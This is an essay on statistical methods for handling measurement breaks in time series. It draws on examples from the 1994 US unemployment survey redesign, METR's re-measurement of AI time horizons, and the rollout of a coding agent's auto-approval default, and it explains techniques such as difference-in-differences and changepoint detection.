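The Current Population Survey, which produces the official US unemployment rate, covers 60,000 households a month. In January 1994 it switched to a reworded questionnaire that interviewers filled in entirely by computer. To measure how this would affect the figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began a parallel survey in July 1992, using the new questionnaire with a separate sample of 12,000 households each month. After a year and a half, the Bureau expected the redesign to raise the unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points, a large change relative to the 1993 average of 6.8%.

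The Bureau then used the old questionnaire in the parallel survey from January to May 1994, while the main survey used the new one. The parallel survey still showed higher unemployment than the main survey, though it should have shown lower unemployment if the new questionnaire had been raising the rate. This suggested that something about the parallel survey itself was raising its figures.

The swap makes it possible to separate the two effects. Let *N* be the effect of the new questionnaire and *P* the effect of being in the parallel survey. The gap between the parallel and the main survey is then

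before the swap: *P* + *N*

after the swap: *P* − *N*

Half the difference between these gaps is *N*, and half their sum is *P*. Polivka and Miller fitted a fuller version of this model to 20 months of data. They estimated *P* at 0.41 points and *N* at 0.079, with a standard error of 0.076 for *N*. These values imply a gap of 0.49 points before the swap, which matches the first estimate, and 0.33 after it. The 95% interval for *N*, the questionnaire's effect, runs from about −0.07 to 0.23 points, which includes zero and lies well below 0.5.

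Several differences could explain the parallel survey's higher figures. It used a crime survey's sample design and had its own supervisors. Some supervisors said that interviewers on the main survey had larger caseloads, which left them less time to pursue households that hadn't responded. Interviewers and respondents may also have acted differently because they knew they were part of an experiment. The data can't show how much each factor mattered.

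The later estimate assumes that each questionnaire worked the same way before and after the swap. One reason to doubt this is that 88% of the parallel households in January 1994 had already answered the new questionnaire, which might have affected their answers to the old one. Polivka and Miller considered this unlikely, because the gap between the surveys didn't shrink or reverse between January and May. A separate model, based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims, also put the effect at about 0.08 points.

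The overall effect was near zero, but some of the underlying figures changed substantially. The adjustment for men aged 65 and over raises their earlier unemployment rate by 69%, and the share of unemployed people classified as re-entering the job market rose by almost 8 percentage points. The maintainer of an autonomy series should estimate the difference separately for new and experienced users, since opposite effects can cancel out in the total.

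A software vendor would repeat the original mistake if it tested a new version on employees or volunteers and compared them with ordinary customers. Drawing both groups at random from the same users avoids most of this problem. The vendor can also keep both groups on the old version for the first week or two, because any difference between them at that stage can't come from the change. If the parallel survey had begun with the old questionnaire, the Bureau would probably have discovered the 0.41-point difference before the redesign.

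Swapping the groups halfway through, as the Bureau did, works well for changes that leave no lasting habits. It is less suitable for auto mode, because people who have spent a month without prompts may not read them as they did before.

Overlaps on this scale are expensive. Polivka and Miller report that a lack of money for a large overlap sample had blocked earlier improvements to the survey. *Measuring discontinuities*, a 2017 discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, reports that in most cases the budget doesn't cover a parallel run large enough for the required precision. Logging every session twice costs a software company much less than interviewing 12,000 households, which is a good reason to do it routinely.

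### METR's change of tasks

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. It measures what agents can do rather than how people use them, so the figures below can't be used to correct a series of turn durations or auto-approve shares. But METR's change of method is one of the few public cases in which someone measured AI systems both the old way and the new way.

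In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and switched the software that runs them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates for seven of the remeasured models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Model | Old value (minutes) | New value (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
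| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The ratio of new to old values varies widely between models. If METR had re-measured only Opus 4.5 and raised every older value by 11%, GPT-4 1106 would have risen from 8.5 to 9.4 minutes instead of falling to 3.6. Because the new values were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

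Some of the variation between models is noise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes with the old tasks and is 170 to 729 with the new ones, so the difference between a 7% and an 11% rise means very little. The fall for GPT-4 1106 is harder to dismiss as noise, because the new value is below the old interval.

METR changed its software and its tasks at the same time, but it also ran the old tasks on both software systems with five models. For Opus 4.5, the new software alone lowered the estimate from 289 to 270 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower with the new software on the old tasks, but the software made little difference when METR ran these two and a third model on the new tasks. An effect found in one comparison may therefore not hold when another part of the method changes.

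In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves behind these estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that an extra term had made the curves too shallow, which generally raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' estimates by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates the correction. This was purely a measurement break, and METR could refit the curves without rerunning any models because it had kept the result of every attempt.

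A vendor can use the method by giving the old and new versions of its agent the same fixed tasks. That would show whether the new version is faster or asks fewer questions, but not whether users respond by giving it bigger jobs or watching it less closely.

### Objections and limits

Some changes are too important to withhold from any users. If Anthropic trusts its finding that auto mode blocks far more dangerous commands than people do, it would be hard to justify keeping thousands of users in Manual mode for two months to estimate the break in the trend more precisely. Similarly, a vendor that fixes a security flaw should give everyone the fix and accept a less certain estimate.

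Part of the comparison is often still possible. While a session runs in auto mode, the software can record which actions would have triggered a prompt under the old rules, without showing the prompt. This dual logging of the permission decision counts the prompts that users no longer see, but it doesn't show how they would have answered. If engineers need a week to release the fix anyway, they can randomise the order in which users receive it during that week, without delaying anyone for the sake of measurement.

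Users may also encounter both versions. In the invented example where a new default lifts the auto-approve share from 34% to 62%, suppose just the announcement prompts some of the holdback group to turn on auto mode, raising that group's share to 39%. The measured gap then shrinks from 28 to 23 points. In April 2026 Anthropic ran a test on 2% of new signups but also changed the public landing page and documentation, where everyone else could see the changes. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, quotes a post that calls this a mistake and says the company had reversed both changes. The test continued, although the comparison group had already been exposed to part of it.

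Contact between users has a similar effect. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) analyses features that connect two people and stay off if either is in the holdout group. In a small experiment on a platform that holds out a fifth of its users, a treated person gets the feature in only about 80% of their connections, so a simple comparison understates its full effect. Developers who share a project's settings or learn habits from each other could similarly make the difference between old and new versions look smaller.

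Assigning whole teams to one version reduces this problem but requires a much larger sample. Suppose each team has 20 developers with 10 sessions each, and sessions by different members of the same team have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect rises from 3.7 to 13.2. Each group then needs about 24,000 developers (1,200 teams) instead of 6,800 for a margin of 1 point.

Analysts can't always keep the old version running. METR re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, and used the old values for models from before 2023 when it calculated the full trend. It ran the new tasks on two models shortly before they were retired, but only with the old software. An analyst who labels sessions with a hosted model can similarly have it label a fixed reference sample before the provider withdraws it. If the provider later replaces the successor too, the analyst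 can link the three classifiers through two comparisons, but the error grows with each comparison. Two independent comparisons, each with a margin of error of 1 point, give a combined margin of about 1.4 points.

A maintainer may also not be allowed to reread old transcripts. Anthropic says that privacy constraints kept its researchers from manually inspecting the data behind its February study. When it re-graded flagged Claude Code sessions for the auto mode announcement, it used only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. These users may differ from the rest, and a classifier may make different errors on their sessions. A maintainer can partly check for this by comparing the old classifier's results for these users with its results for everyone, but groups that match under the old classifier may still differ under the new one.

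It is better to label each new session with both classifiers before its transcript is deleted on schedule, and keep only the labels. This gives a paired comparison for all users whose sessions the company may analyse, without keeping transcripts any longer. It covers only sessions recorded after the double labelling starts, so the company has to choose the new classifier at least a week or two before it retires the old one.

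## Estimate a known break when there was no overlap

Many maintainers learn about a change from the release notes, after the old version is gone. They still have the series, the date of the change and sometimes a group of users who got the change later. To estimate the step, they have to predict what the values would have been without the change and subtract that prediction from the recorded values. They can base the prediction on the series' own past, on related series or on the users who got the change later.

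### Continue the old trend

Interrupted time series regression fits one straight line to the values before a change and another to the values after it. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, use a model of this form:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *b*·*t* + *d*·*D* + *g*·(*t* − *T*)·*D* + error

Here *y*(*t*) is the value in week *t*, and *T* is the first week with the new version. *D* is 0 before *T* and 1 from *T* onward, so the terms with *D* apply only after the change. The old line has the value *a* at week 0 and rises by *b* each week (this *b* is not the behaviour term used earlier). The step *d* is the gap in week *T* between the new line and the continuation of the old one. The change in slope is *g*, and the error is the difference between *y*(*t*) and the line.

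In the invented series from the first section, *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 29.5, so the old line predicts 34.5% for week 10. The recorded share is 62%, so *d* is 27.5 points. The slope is the same after the change, so *g* is zero.

Some textbooks and software multiply *D* by *t* instead of by *t* − *T*, as Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) do in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*. The fitted lines are the same, but the coefficient of *D* is now the gap between them at week 0. If the share had risen by one point a week after the change, the step in week 10 would still be 27.5, but this coefficient would be 22.5.

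These estimates assume that the old trend would have continued. The assumption makes little difference at first. If growth had been about to stop at 34%, the estimated effect in week 10 would be 28 points instead of 27.5. By week 16, the old trend line reaches 37.5%, so the estimated effect is 27.5 points if the trend would have continued and 31 if it would have stopped. The regression can't show which is right, because nobody observed those weeks without the new default.

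The analyst should also decide what shape of break to expect before looking at the data. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the shape that fits best makes the analyst more likely to mistake chance for an effect. In their example, Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places, they assumed a step with no change of slope because earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risks of passive smoking fade quickly. They found about 11% fewer hospital admissions for acute coronary events. They also name a possible rival cause, a new diagnostic test that Italian hospitals had been adopting since 2000. In an autonomy series, a change of logging or classifier could bias the estimate in the same way.

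A model with a single break date doesn't fit a change that spreads over several weeks as users update their software. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, gave such transition periods their own segment and left that segment out when they calculated the step.

### Errors that last for weeks

Ordinary regression treats each week's error as independent of the last. In an autonomy series, a holiday or a wave of new users can keep the share above or below its trend for several weeks, so neighbouring errors resemble each other. Because of this autocorrelation, 16 weeks of data contain less information than 16 independent values.

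Suppose the weekly values in the invented series scatter around the two lines with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the step has a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% margin of about 2.2. If the scatter is the same size but neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error rises to about 1.2 points. The standard error reported by ordinary regression would typically fall to about 0.8, making the interval too narrow, because the fitted lines tilt to follow runs of high and low weeks and the remaining errors understate the scatter.

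In simulations, Turner and colleagues found that all the methods they tested gave unbiased estimates of the step but generally produced intervals that were too narrow. They prefer ordinary regression for series with fewer than 12 points. For longer series, they prefer restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates the autocorrelation with less bias. They advise against relying on the Durbin–Watson test, the usual check for autocorrelation, unless the series is long. With 48 points and a true autocorrelation of 0.2, the test detected autocorrelation in only 7% of simulations.

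The choice of method can decide whether a small step looks real. On 34 months of hospital infection rates, the methods gave similar estimates of the drop after a new cleaning routine, but their p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. In the re-analysis of 190 published series, pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of cases. These disagreements don't cast doubt on a step of 27.5 points. For a step of 2 points, the maintainer should choose the method in advance and report the interval, not just whether it excludes zero.

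### Let the trend bend

A straight line is a poor description of a series whose growth speeds up and slows down. Official statisticians often use a structural time series model instead, which estimates the trend, any seasonal pattern and the break together. In the simplest version from van den Brakel and Roels (2010), in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, the recorded value is

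*y*(*t*) = *L*(*t*) + *β*·*D* + error

*L* is the level of the trend, and *β* is the step. Each period, the level rises by the current slope, and the slope changes by a small random amount. The model estimates the typical size of those changes from the data, so the trend can bend gradually while *β* captures a sudden jump at *T*. With daily data, a maintainer would also add a weekly pattern.

If the categories add up to 100%, the steps have to add up to zero. Van den Brakel and Roels built this constraint into their model, which made the estimates more precise. A maintainer who publishes the share of sessions in every permission mode could use the same constraint. A share also can't fall below zero, yet subtracting 27.5 points from a group of users at 20% would give a negative number. One solution is to model the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder. On that scale, the rise from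 34.5% to 62% is a step of 1.13, and removing it from 20% leaves 7.5%.

The model's main weakness is that it attributes any sudden change at *T* to the break. In 2005 Statistics Netherlands changed the interview method and questionnaire of its crime survey without a parallel run. Estimated offences jumped just when the ministry responsible was trying to bring crime down. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) says this was the first time the office used such a model to separate the effect of a redesign from real change. The correction depends on the assumption that crime itself didn't jump that year. The paper gives the start of the global financial crisis as an example of a real change that could coincide with a redesign.

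Estimates also change as new data arrive. Van den Brakel and Roels studied a Dutch survey that switched from home visits to telephone interviews in 2005. With data up to 2006, they estimated a step of 4.3 points in the share of people who always separate chemical waste. Adding one more year of data reduced the estimate to 3.1, and to 1.9 in a version of the model without the constraint. The series had only 11 annual values, three of them after the change.

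Waiting for more data doesn't always make the estimate precise enough. In a simulation of the Australian labour force survey, van den Brakel and colleagues found that estimates made without a parallel run took about 12 months to settle. Even then, their standard error was about 1.2%, above the 0.9% required. A weekly autonomy series would produce 12 values in under three months, but the vendor will probably have changed something else by then.

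### Predict the missing weeks from other series

Other series can sometimes show that something unusual happened in the week of the change, which the target series' own past can't. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) adds control series to the structural model. The model estimates how the target series moved with the controls before the change, then uses the controls' later values to predict what the target would have been without the change. The estimated effect is each week's recorded value minus its predicted value.

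Suppose, with invented figures, that before some plans got a new default, their auto-approve share moved by 1.2 points for every 1-point move in the share on other plans. In week 10, the share on the other plans rises by 1.5 points. The predicted share for the changed plans is then 34 + (1.2 × 1.5) = 35.8%, and the step is 26.2 points. If whatever raised the share on the other plans also raised it on the changed plans, the regression's estimate of 27.5 points was too high.

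Brodersen and colleagues at Google tested the method on a six-week advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 randomly assigned US regions. Using the regions without the campaign as controls, they estimated 88,400 extra clicks, compared with 84,700 from the conventional analysis. When they replaced the control regions with general search volumes for the advertiser's industry, they got 85,900. The match is encouraging but partly luck, because the model's interval for the increase ran from 13% to 30% in the first analysis, while the conventional analysis gave 19% to 22%. The test also covered only one campaign, which had a large effect, and in their simulations the model missed about 90% of effects of 1% or less.

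The method assumes that the change does not affect the controls and that the relationship between the controls and the target stays the same. News of a new default can reach users on the other plans, as it can reach a holdback group, and make the estimated step too small. The relationship could also change for unrelated reasons, for example if many hobbyists joined only the cheaper plans. Even when both conditions hold, the interval widens with every week after the change, so the estimate for the first month is more reliable than the one for the sixth.

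Brodersen and colleagues also ran the model on the regions without the campaign, where they should have seen no effect, and got an increase of 2% with an interval from −6% to 10%. A maintainer can run a similar check by applying the model to past weeks in which nothing changed. If it estimates steps of 3 points in those weeks, a 3-point step after a release is very little evidence that the release caused it.

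### Compare with users who changed later

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group more simply. It subtracts the change in a group that kept the old version from the change in the group that got the new one:

step = (after − before, changed plans) − (after − before, unchanged plans)

In the invented example, the share rises by 28 points on the changed plans and 1.5 points on the unchanged ones, so the estimate is 26.5 points. This is a point lower than the regression's estimate, because the unchanged plans rose by a point more than the old trend of half a point a week. It is slightly higher than the estimate from the control series, because it assumes that both groups would have risen by the same amount without the change.

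*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) calls that assumption parallel trends. The groups may start at different levels, as long as their averages would have changed equally without the new version. The method also assumes that the new version had no effect before one group received it and that it didn't affect the other group.

For shares, "equally" can mean by the same number of percentage points or by the same amount on the log-ratio scale. If the unchanged plans went from 20% to 21.5%, the same rise on the log-ratio scale would take the changed plans from 34% to 36.1%, and the estimate would be 25.9 points instead of the 26.5 given by percentage points. The difference is small here, but it grows when the groups start far apart or the comparison group moves a lot.

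Analysts often check for parallel trends by comparing the groups in the weeks before the change. Roth and colleagues note that these tests often lack the power to detect a difference in trends, so passing one is only weak evidence that the trends were parallel. Analysts can instead assume that the trends diverged no more after the change than before it. If the gap between the plans never moved by more than one point in a week before the default changed, the estimate becomes a range of 25.5 to 27.5 points, before accounting for sampling error.

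Sampling error is easy to understate when a vendor changes the default for whole plans, because an event on one plan can affect all its users at once. Roth and colleagues advise calculating standard errors at the level at which the change was assigned, which here is the plan. They also warn that the usual methods can perform poorly with few treated groups, and three plans are very few, even if they have hundreds of thousands of users.

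The comparison group must also still be on the old version. Suppose a second group of plans gets the default six weeks later and its share rises by 20 points in a month. Over that month, the share on the first plans rises by another 3 points because people there are still getting used to auto mode. Comparing the second group with the first plans gives an estimate of 17 points, even if the true effect is 20. Roth and colleagues call this a "forbidden" comparison, and it can give the estimated effect the wrong sign.

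### The auto mode rollout

Most of this design's assumptions are questionable for Claude Code's move to auto mode, even though the timing seems to suit the design. Pro, Max and Team users got the new default about six weeks before Enterprise and API customers.

Enterprise users differ from Pro subscribers in their work, their rules and who chooses their settings. A constant difference would cancel out, but Enterprise use may grow at a different pace or fall more during the August holidays. The change also reached part of the comparison group, because Anthropic let Enterprise administrators make auto mode the default before the general switch. One administrator can switch a whole company, as happened with all 550 employees at Garner Health. If administrators responsible for a tenth of Enterprise sessions did this in the same week and the share in those sessions rose by 25 points, the comparison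 group's share would rise by 2.5 points and the estimate would be too low by the same amount.

Users had a week's notice and may have changed their behavior before the default took effect, so the baseline has to come from before August 7. On that day, Anthropic also stopped charging for the classifier on the plans that were about to get the default. Comparing those plans with Enterprise therefore gives the combined effect of the notice, the price change and the default.

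The later stage of the rollout helps a little, because Enterprise customers stopped paying for the classifier in most sessions on September 19 but didn't get the default until September 28. A rise in the share during those nine days would suggest that the charge had held some of them back, while a flat share would suggest that it hadn't mattered much. Anthropic had promised to notify Enterprise administrators before the switch, so the notice could account for some of any rise. Anthropic's announcement leaves the Ultra plan out of one list of affected plans and includes it in another, so it's unclear whether Ultra customers lost the charge without getting the default.

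Users with pinned settings kept the old default on plans where it changed, but they are nearly useless as a comparison group for the auto-approve share. Someone who has pinned Manual mode will stay near 0% whatever happens, so their flat line doesn't show what other users would have done without the change.

Users who pinned their settings are a risky comparison group for other measures too, because they selected themselves. *When Do Outcome Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (2022) shows in simulations that parallel trends can fail when past outcomes influence who gets a treatment, because unusual values tend to return to normal. Suppose some users usually interrupt 9% of turns, but pinned Manual mode just after a bad week in which they interrupted 12%. Their rate then falls by 3 points on its own. If the users who got auto mode stay at 9%, the comparison shows a false 3-point rise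 in interruptions. Using people who had pinned their settings months earlier reduces this problem.

Several comparison groups are better than one. *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) develops a method for using several, which can include groups that get the change later. Here, an analyst could compare against Enterprise, direct API and cloud-provider customers, although the July 10 changes on Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI make cloud-provider customers a less reliable baseline.

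*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that nobody can test parallel trends when everyone changes at once, but that a staggered change can allow a partial test. Between August 14 and September 24, none of these three groups had the new default. If their shares moved apart during those weeks, they can't all have followed the path Pro users would have taken. It is reassuring if they moved together, but all three groups may consist mostly of businesses and share the same bias.

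### When two changes arrive on the same day

Suppose a vendor releases a new model and a new default on the same day, and the auto-approve share rises by 23 points for everyone. The new model could have added nothing or 5 points, or it could have lowered the share by 2 points while the new default raised it by 25. A regression with a separate *D* for each change can't separate their effects, because both variables are 0 before that day and 1 after it. Neither a longer series nor a structural model solves this. Van den Brakel and Roels had the same problem when their survey changed its interview method, questionnaire and season together, and their structural model estimated only the total effect. Separating the effects requires data on users who got one change without the other.

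Differences between software versions can provide users who got one change but not the other. If the model changes on the vendor's servers but the new default requires a recent version of the program, people with an old version get only the new model. People with old versions may also differ from people with recent ones in other ways, so it helps to compare the same two groups on plans that got the model but not the default.

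| Group (invented data) | New model | New default | Change in auto-approve share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed plans, recent version | Yes | Yes | +27 points |
| Changed plans, old version | Yes | No | +4 points |
| Unchanged plans, recent version | Yes | No | +5 points |
| Unchanged plans, old version | Yes | No | +3 points |

On the changed plans, users with a recent version gained 23 points more than users with an older one. On the unchanged plans, where the default can't be the reason, they gained 2 points more. The difference between these gaps, 21 points, is the estimated effect of the default. This method, called a triple difference, assumes that without the default change, the gap between recent and old versions would have changed equally on both sets of plans.

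*Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) examines the case where the change also affects the comparison subgroup. If the announcement led some people with old versions to turn on auto mode themselves, the 21 points measure how much more the change affected users with recent versions than users with old ones, which is less than its full effect on users with recent versions.

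The July 10 release, for example, opened auto mode on Bedrock and Vertex AI and also made Opus 4.8 the default model there. Customers already using Opus 4.8 got only easier access to auto mode, while customers who stayed in Manual mode got only the new model. If turns got longer only in the first group, auto mode would be the more likely cause. Because customers chose their own models and modes, this comparison can suggest a cause but can't reliably measure its effect.

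Where everyone got both the new model and auto mode, other measures may still help. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding an outcome that the intervention shouldn't affect. The permission mode should hardly change how fast a model generates text, so a jump in tokens per second probably came from the model. But that doesn't show how much of the rise in turn duration the model caused. The number of clarifying questions is less useful, because a new model may ask fewer and auto mode also discourages them.

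Even a session's starting mode is an imperfect test of the default. Auto mode doesn't support some older models, so the auto-approve share could rise because users switch from those models to a new one. An analyst can check this by counting only users who were already on a supported model.

A vendor can also create evidence by reversing one of the changes, as Anthropic did in October with the new default for some scripted runs. If a measure jumped when the default changed and fell by a similar amount when the old default returned, the default was probably the cause. Without such evidence, the maintainer should report one step for the release and name both changes as possible causes.

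## Search for breaks that nobody recorded

Change records always have gaps, because vendors change things without announcing them and don't notice every bug. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A maintainer can look for unrecorded breaks in the series itself. The methods differ mainly in how much the analyst has to know in advance. The less the analyst knows, the larger a break has to be to stand out from the noise.

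### A single break

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, is for a date chosen in advance. The analyst fits one model to the whole series, then separate models to the weeks before and after the date, and compares the errors:

*F* = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)]

*S*₀ is the sum of squared errors for the single model, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums for the two separate models, and *n* is the number of weeks. *k* is the number of parameters in each model, which is 1 for a constant level and 2 for a level with a trend. A large *F* means that splitting the series improves the fit by more than chance alone would. For a constant level, *F* is the square of the ordinary *t* value.

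In an invented example, an auto-approve share averages 30% for eight weeks and 32% for the next eight, with a weekly standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference has a standard error of 1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.75 points, so *t* is 2 / 0.75 = 2.67. This exceeds 2.14, the 5% threshold for 16 weeks of data when the break date is fixed in advance.

The analyst may instead have chosen the date because the chart seemed to rise there. Every series has a date with the largest difference, even if it has no break. In a long series of pure noise, testing every date in the middle 70% against the usual threshold of 1.96 would flag at least one about 40% of the time, and searching closer to the ends would raise that further. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the stricter thresholds needed for this kind of search. The analyst calculates *F* at every date except those near the ends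 of the series and compares the largest value with the stricter threshold. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, published a corrected table of these thresholds.

| Dates searched | 5% limit for the largest *F* | Equivalent *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 1.95 |
| Middle 20% | 6.40 | 2.53 |
| Middle 30% | 6.97 | 2.64 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 2.95 |
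| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 3.12 |

Analysts usually search the middle 70% of the series. The example's *F* of 7.11 is below the limit of 8.68 for that range and just misses the 10% limit of 7.12. It would have exceeded the lower limit for the middle 30%, or about five weeks, if the analyst had chosen that range beforehand. Narrowing the search to the weeks when someone suspects a change therefore helps, as long as they choose those weeks before seeing the chart. The limits are for long series, so they are only approximate for 16 weeks.

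Autocorrelation weakens the result further. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction multiplies the variance by (1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 3, which cuts *t* from 2.67 to about 1.5. That correction is a little too strong for such short segments, and an exact calculation gives 1.8. Either way, the step is no longer significant, even when tested at a date fixed in advance.

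A real break can still fail the test. With independent noise, a 2-point step passes the fixed-date threshold about 70% of the time, but it passes the stricter limit at its true date only about 40% of the time. Raising that 40% to 80% would take about 16 weeks of data on each side of the break, or a step of 2.8 points.

Steps that pass tend to be overestimated. With a standard error of 0.75, the measured step has to exceed 2.2 points to reach a *t* of 2.95, so a true 2-point step passes only when noise has exaggerated it. The 2-point steps that pass have an average measured size of about 2.7 points. A maintainer who finds a break by searching should therefore estimate its size from other data, such as a comparison group or re-labelled transcripts.

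A jump in the latest week needs a different test, because there is almost no data after it. *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) covers cases with as few as one observation after the possible change. The test compares the newest weeks with earlier stretches of the same length. With fewer than about 20 earlier weeks to compare, even the largest jump on record can't be significant at the 5% level.

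### Several breaks

A series that runs for a year or more may have several breaks. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an algorithm that finds the break dates that minimize the total squared error for any given number of breaks. A year of weekly data allows 20,825 ways to place three breaks but contains only 1,378 possible segments. The algorithm calculates the error of each segment once and combines the results, so it doesn't have to fit every combination separately.

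Bai and Perron also show how to choose the number of breaks and calculate confidence intervals for their dates. These intervals are worth checking in a second program. *Validating multiple structural change models* reproduced most of Bai and Perron's findings but not some of the intervals, apparently because of numerical problems in the original software. According to the software vendor Estima, the method also can't fit a trend that bends without a jump, a limitation that matters for gradual changes.

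PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) finds the number and dates of the breaks together. Killick and colleagues introduced it in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). It adds a fixed penalty, *β*, for every segment, so an extra break is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than *β*. In the form given in *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016), the lowest total up to week *v* is

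*Q*(*v*) = minimum over *u* < *v* of [*Q*(*u*) + *C*(*u* + 1 to *v*) + *β*]

Here *u* is the last week before the current segment, and *C* is the segment's fitting error, for example the sum of squared deviations from its mean. *Q*(0) is zero. The table shows the calculation for six weekly shares with a penalty of 10.

| Week | Share (invented) | Total without a break | Lowest total | Last break |
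|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 33 | 14.5 | 14.5 | None |
| 3 | 30 | 16 | 16 | None |
| 4 | 38 | 52.75 | 26 | After week 3 |
| 5 | 41 | 107.2 | 30.5 | After week 3 |
| 6 | 38 | 118 | 32 | After week 3 |

In week 3, the single segment has a mean of 31 and squared deviations of 1, 4 and 1. These sum to 6, and the penalty brings the total to 16. In week 4, the algorithm compares four totals: 52.75 for a single segment, 52.67 for a break after week 1, 56.5 for a break after week 2, and 26 for a break after week 3. The last total is 26 because the break adds only a second penalty of 10 to the 16 from week 3.

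The algorithm then prunes any *u* for which *Q*(*u*) + *C*(*u* + 1 to *v*) is at least *Q*(*v*), because that *u* can never again be the best place for the last break. In week 4, this removes *u* = 0, 1 and 2. By week 6, the algorithm has to compare only breaks after weeks 3, 4 and 5, which give totals of 32, 40.5 and 40.5. It chooses week 3 and then looks up the best solution for weeks 1 to 3, which has no break.

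Speed hardly matters for a series of a hundred weekly values, but pruning saves time on long ones. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) explains that PELT's running time grows with the square of the series' length in the worst case, but in proportion to the length on average if longer series have more breaks.

The choice of penalty matters much more. In the earlier 16-week example, splitting the series reduces the squared error by 16, so PELT accepts the 2-point step only if the penalty is below 16. A common choice, twice the noise variance times the logarithm of the number of weeks, is 12.5 here, so PELT would accept the step. With a penalty equivalent to Andrews's 5% limit, which is 19.5, PELT would reject it. The maintainer should set the penalty in advance, for example by simulating series with realistic noise and no breaks. A minimum segment length also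 helps, since the break that PELT found in week 4 was based on a single value that could have been a spike.

### Monitoring new data

The methods so far look back over a finished series. For live monitoring, a simple option is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up how far recent values exceed the expected level:

*S*(*t*) = the larger of 0 and *S*(*t* − 1) + *y*(*t*) − expected level − *k*

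The allowance *k* is usually half the size of the step the maintainer wants to detect, and *S* triggers the alarm when it exceeds a limit *h*. Suppose the expected share is 30%, *k* is 1 percentage point and *h* is 4.5 points. If the next three weeks are 33%, 32% and 34%, *S* rises to 2, then 3, then 6, and triggers the alarm in the third week. A second sum can detect falls.

With independent, normally distributed noise of 1.5 points, these settings detect a 2-point rise in about five weeks on average and produce a false alarm about once every 280 weeks. But a maintainer who watches 50 independent series this way will get a false alarm about every six weeks. If the share was already climbing, the expected level has to rise with it, or the steady trend will eventually trigger the alarm.

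Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for each possible run length, which is the time since the last break. Each week, the run length grows by one or, if there is a break, drops to zero. The maintainer chooses a hazard rate, the chance of a break in any one week. The method then updates the probabilities using this rate and how well the new value fits each possible run.

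Suppose a share has been steady at 34% with noise of 1.5 points, the hazard rate is 5%, and the maintainer expects values after a break to scatter around 34% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The next value is 38%. A new run is almost five times as likely as the old one to produce that value, but breaks are rare, so the probability of a new run is only about 20%. If the following week is also 38%, the probability that a new run began in one of those two weeks rises to about 87%. The method assumes that values within a run are independent and come from one distribution, as *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) describes. This assumption is its main weakness for autonomy data, because a steady trend or a long holiday can look like a new run.

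### How often the methods are wrong

The best evidence comes from software performance testing, where engineers look for releases that made a program slower. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on measurements from three large systems. With default settings, on average, 28% of the changes that the methods reported were false, meaning that none of five experts had marked them. Choosing the best settings for each series cut this to 8%, but that is a best case because it required knowing the experts' answers. The most accurate method, binary segmentation, splits a series at its clearest break and then repeats the search within each part. With default settings, it found 83% of the marked changes, and 6% of the changes it reported were false.

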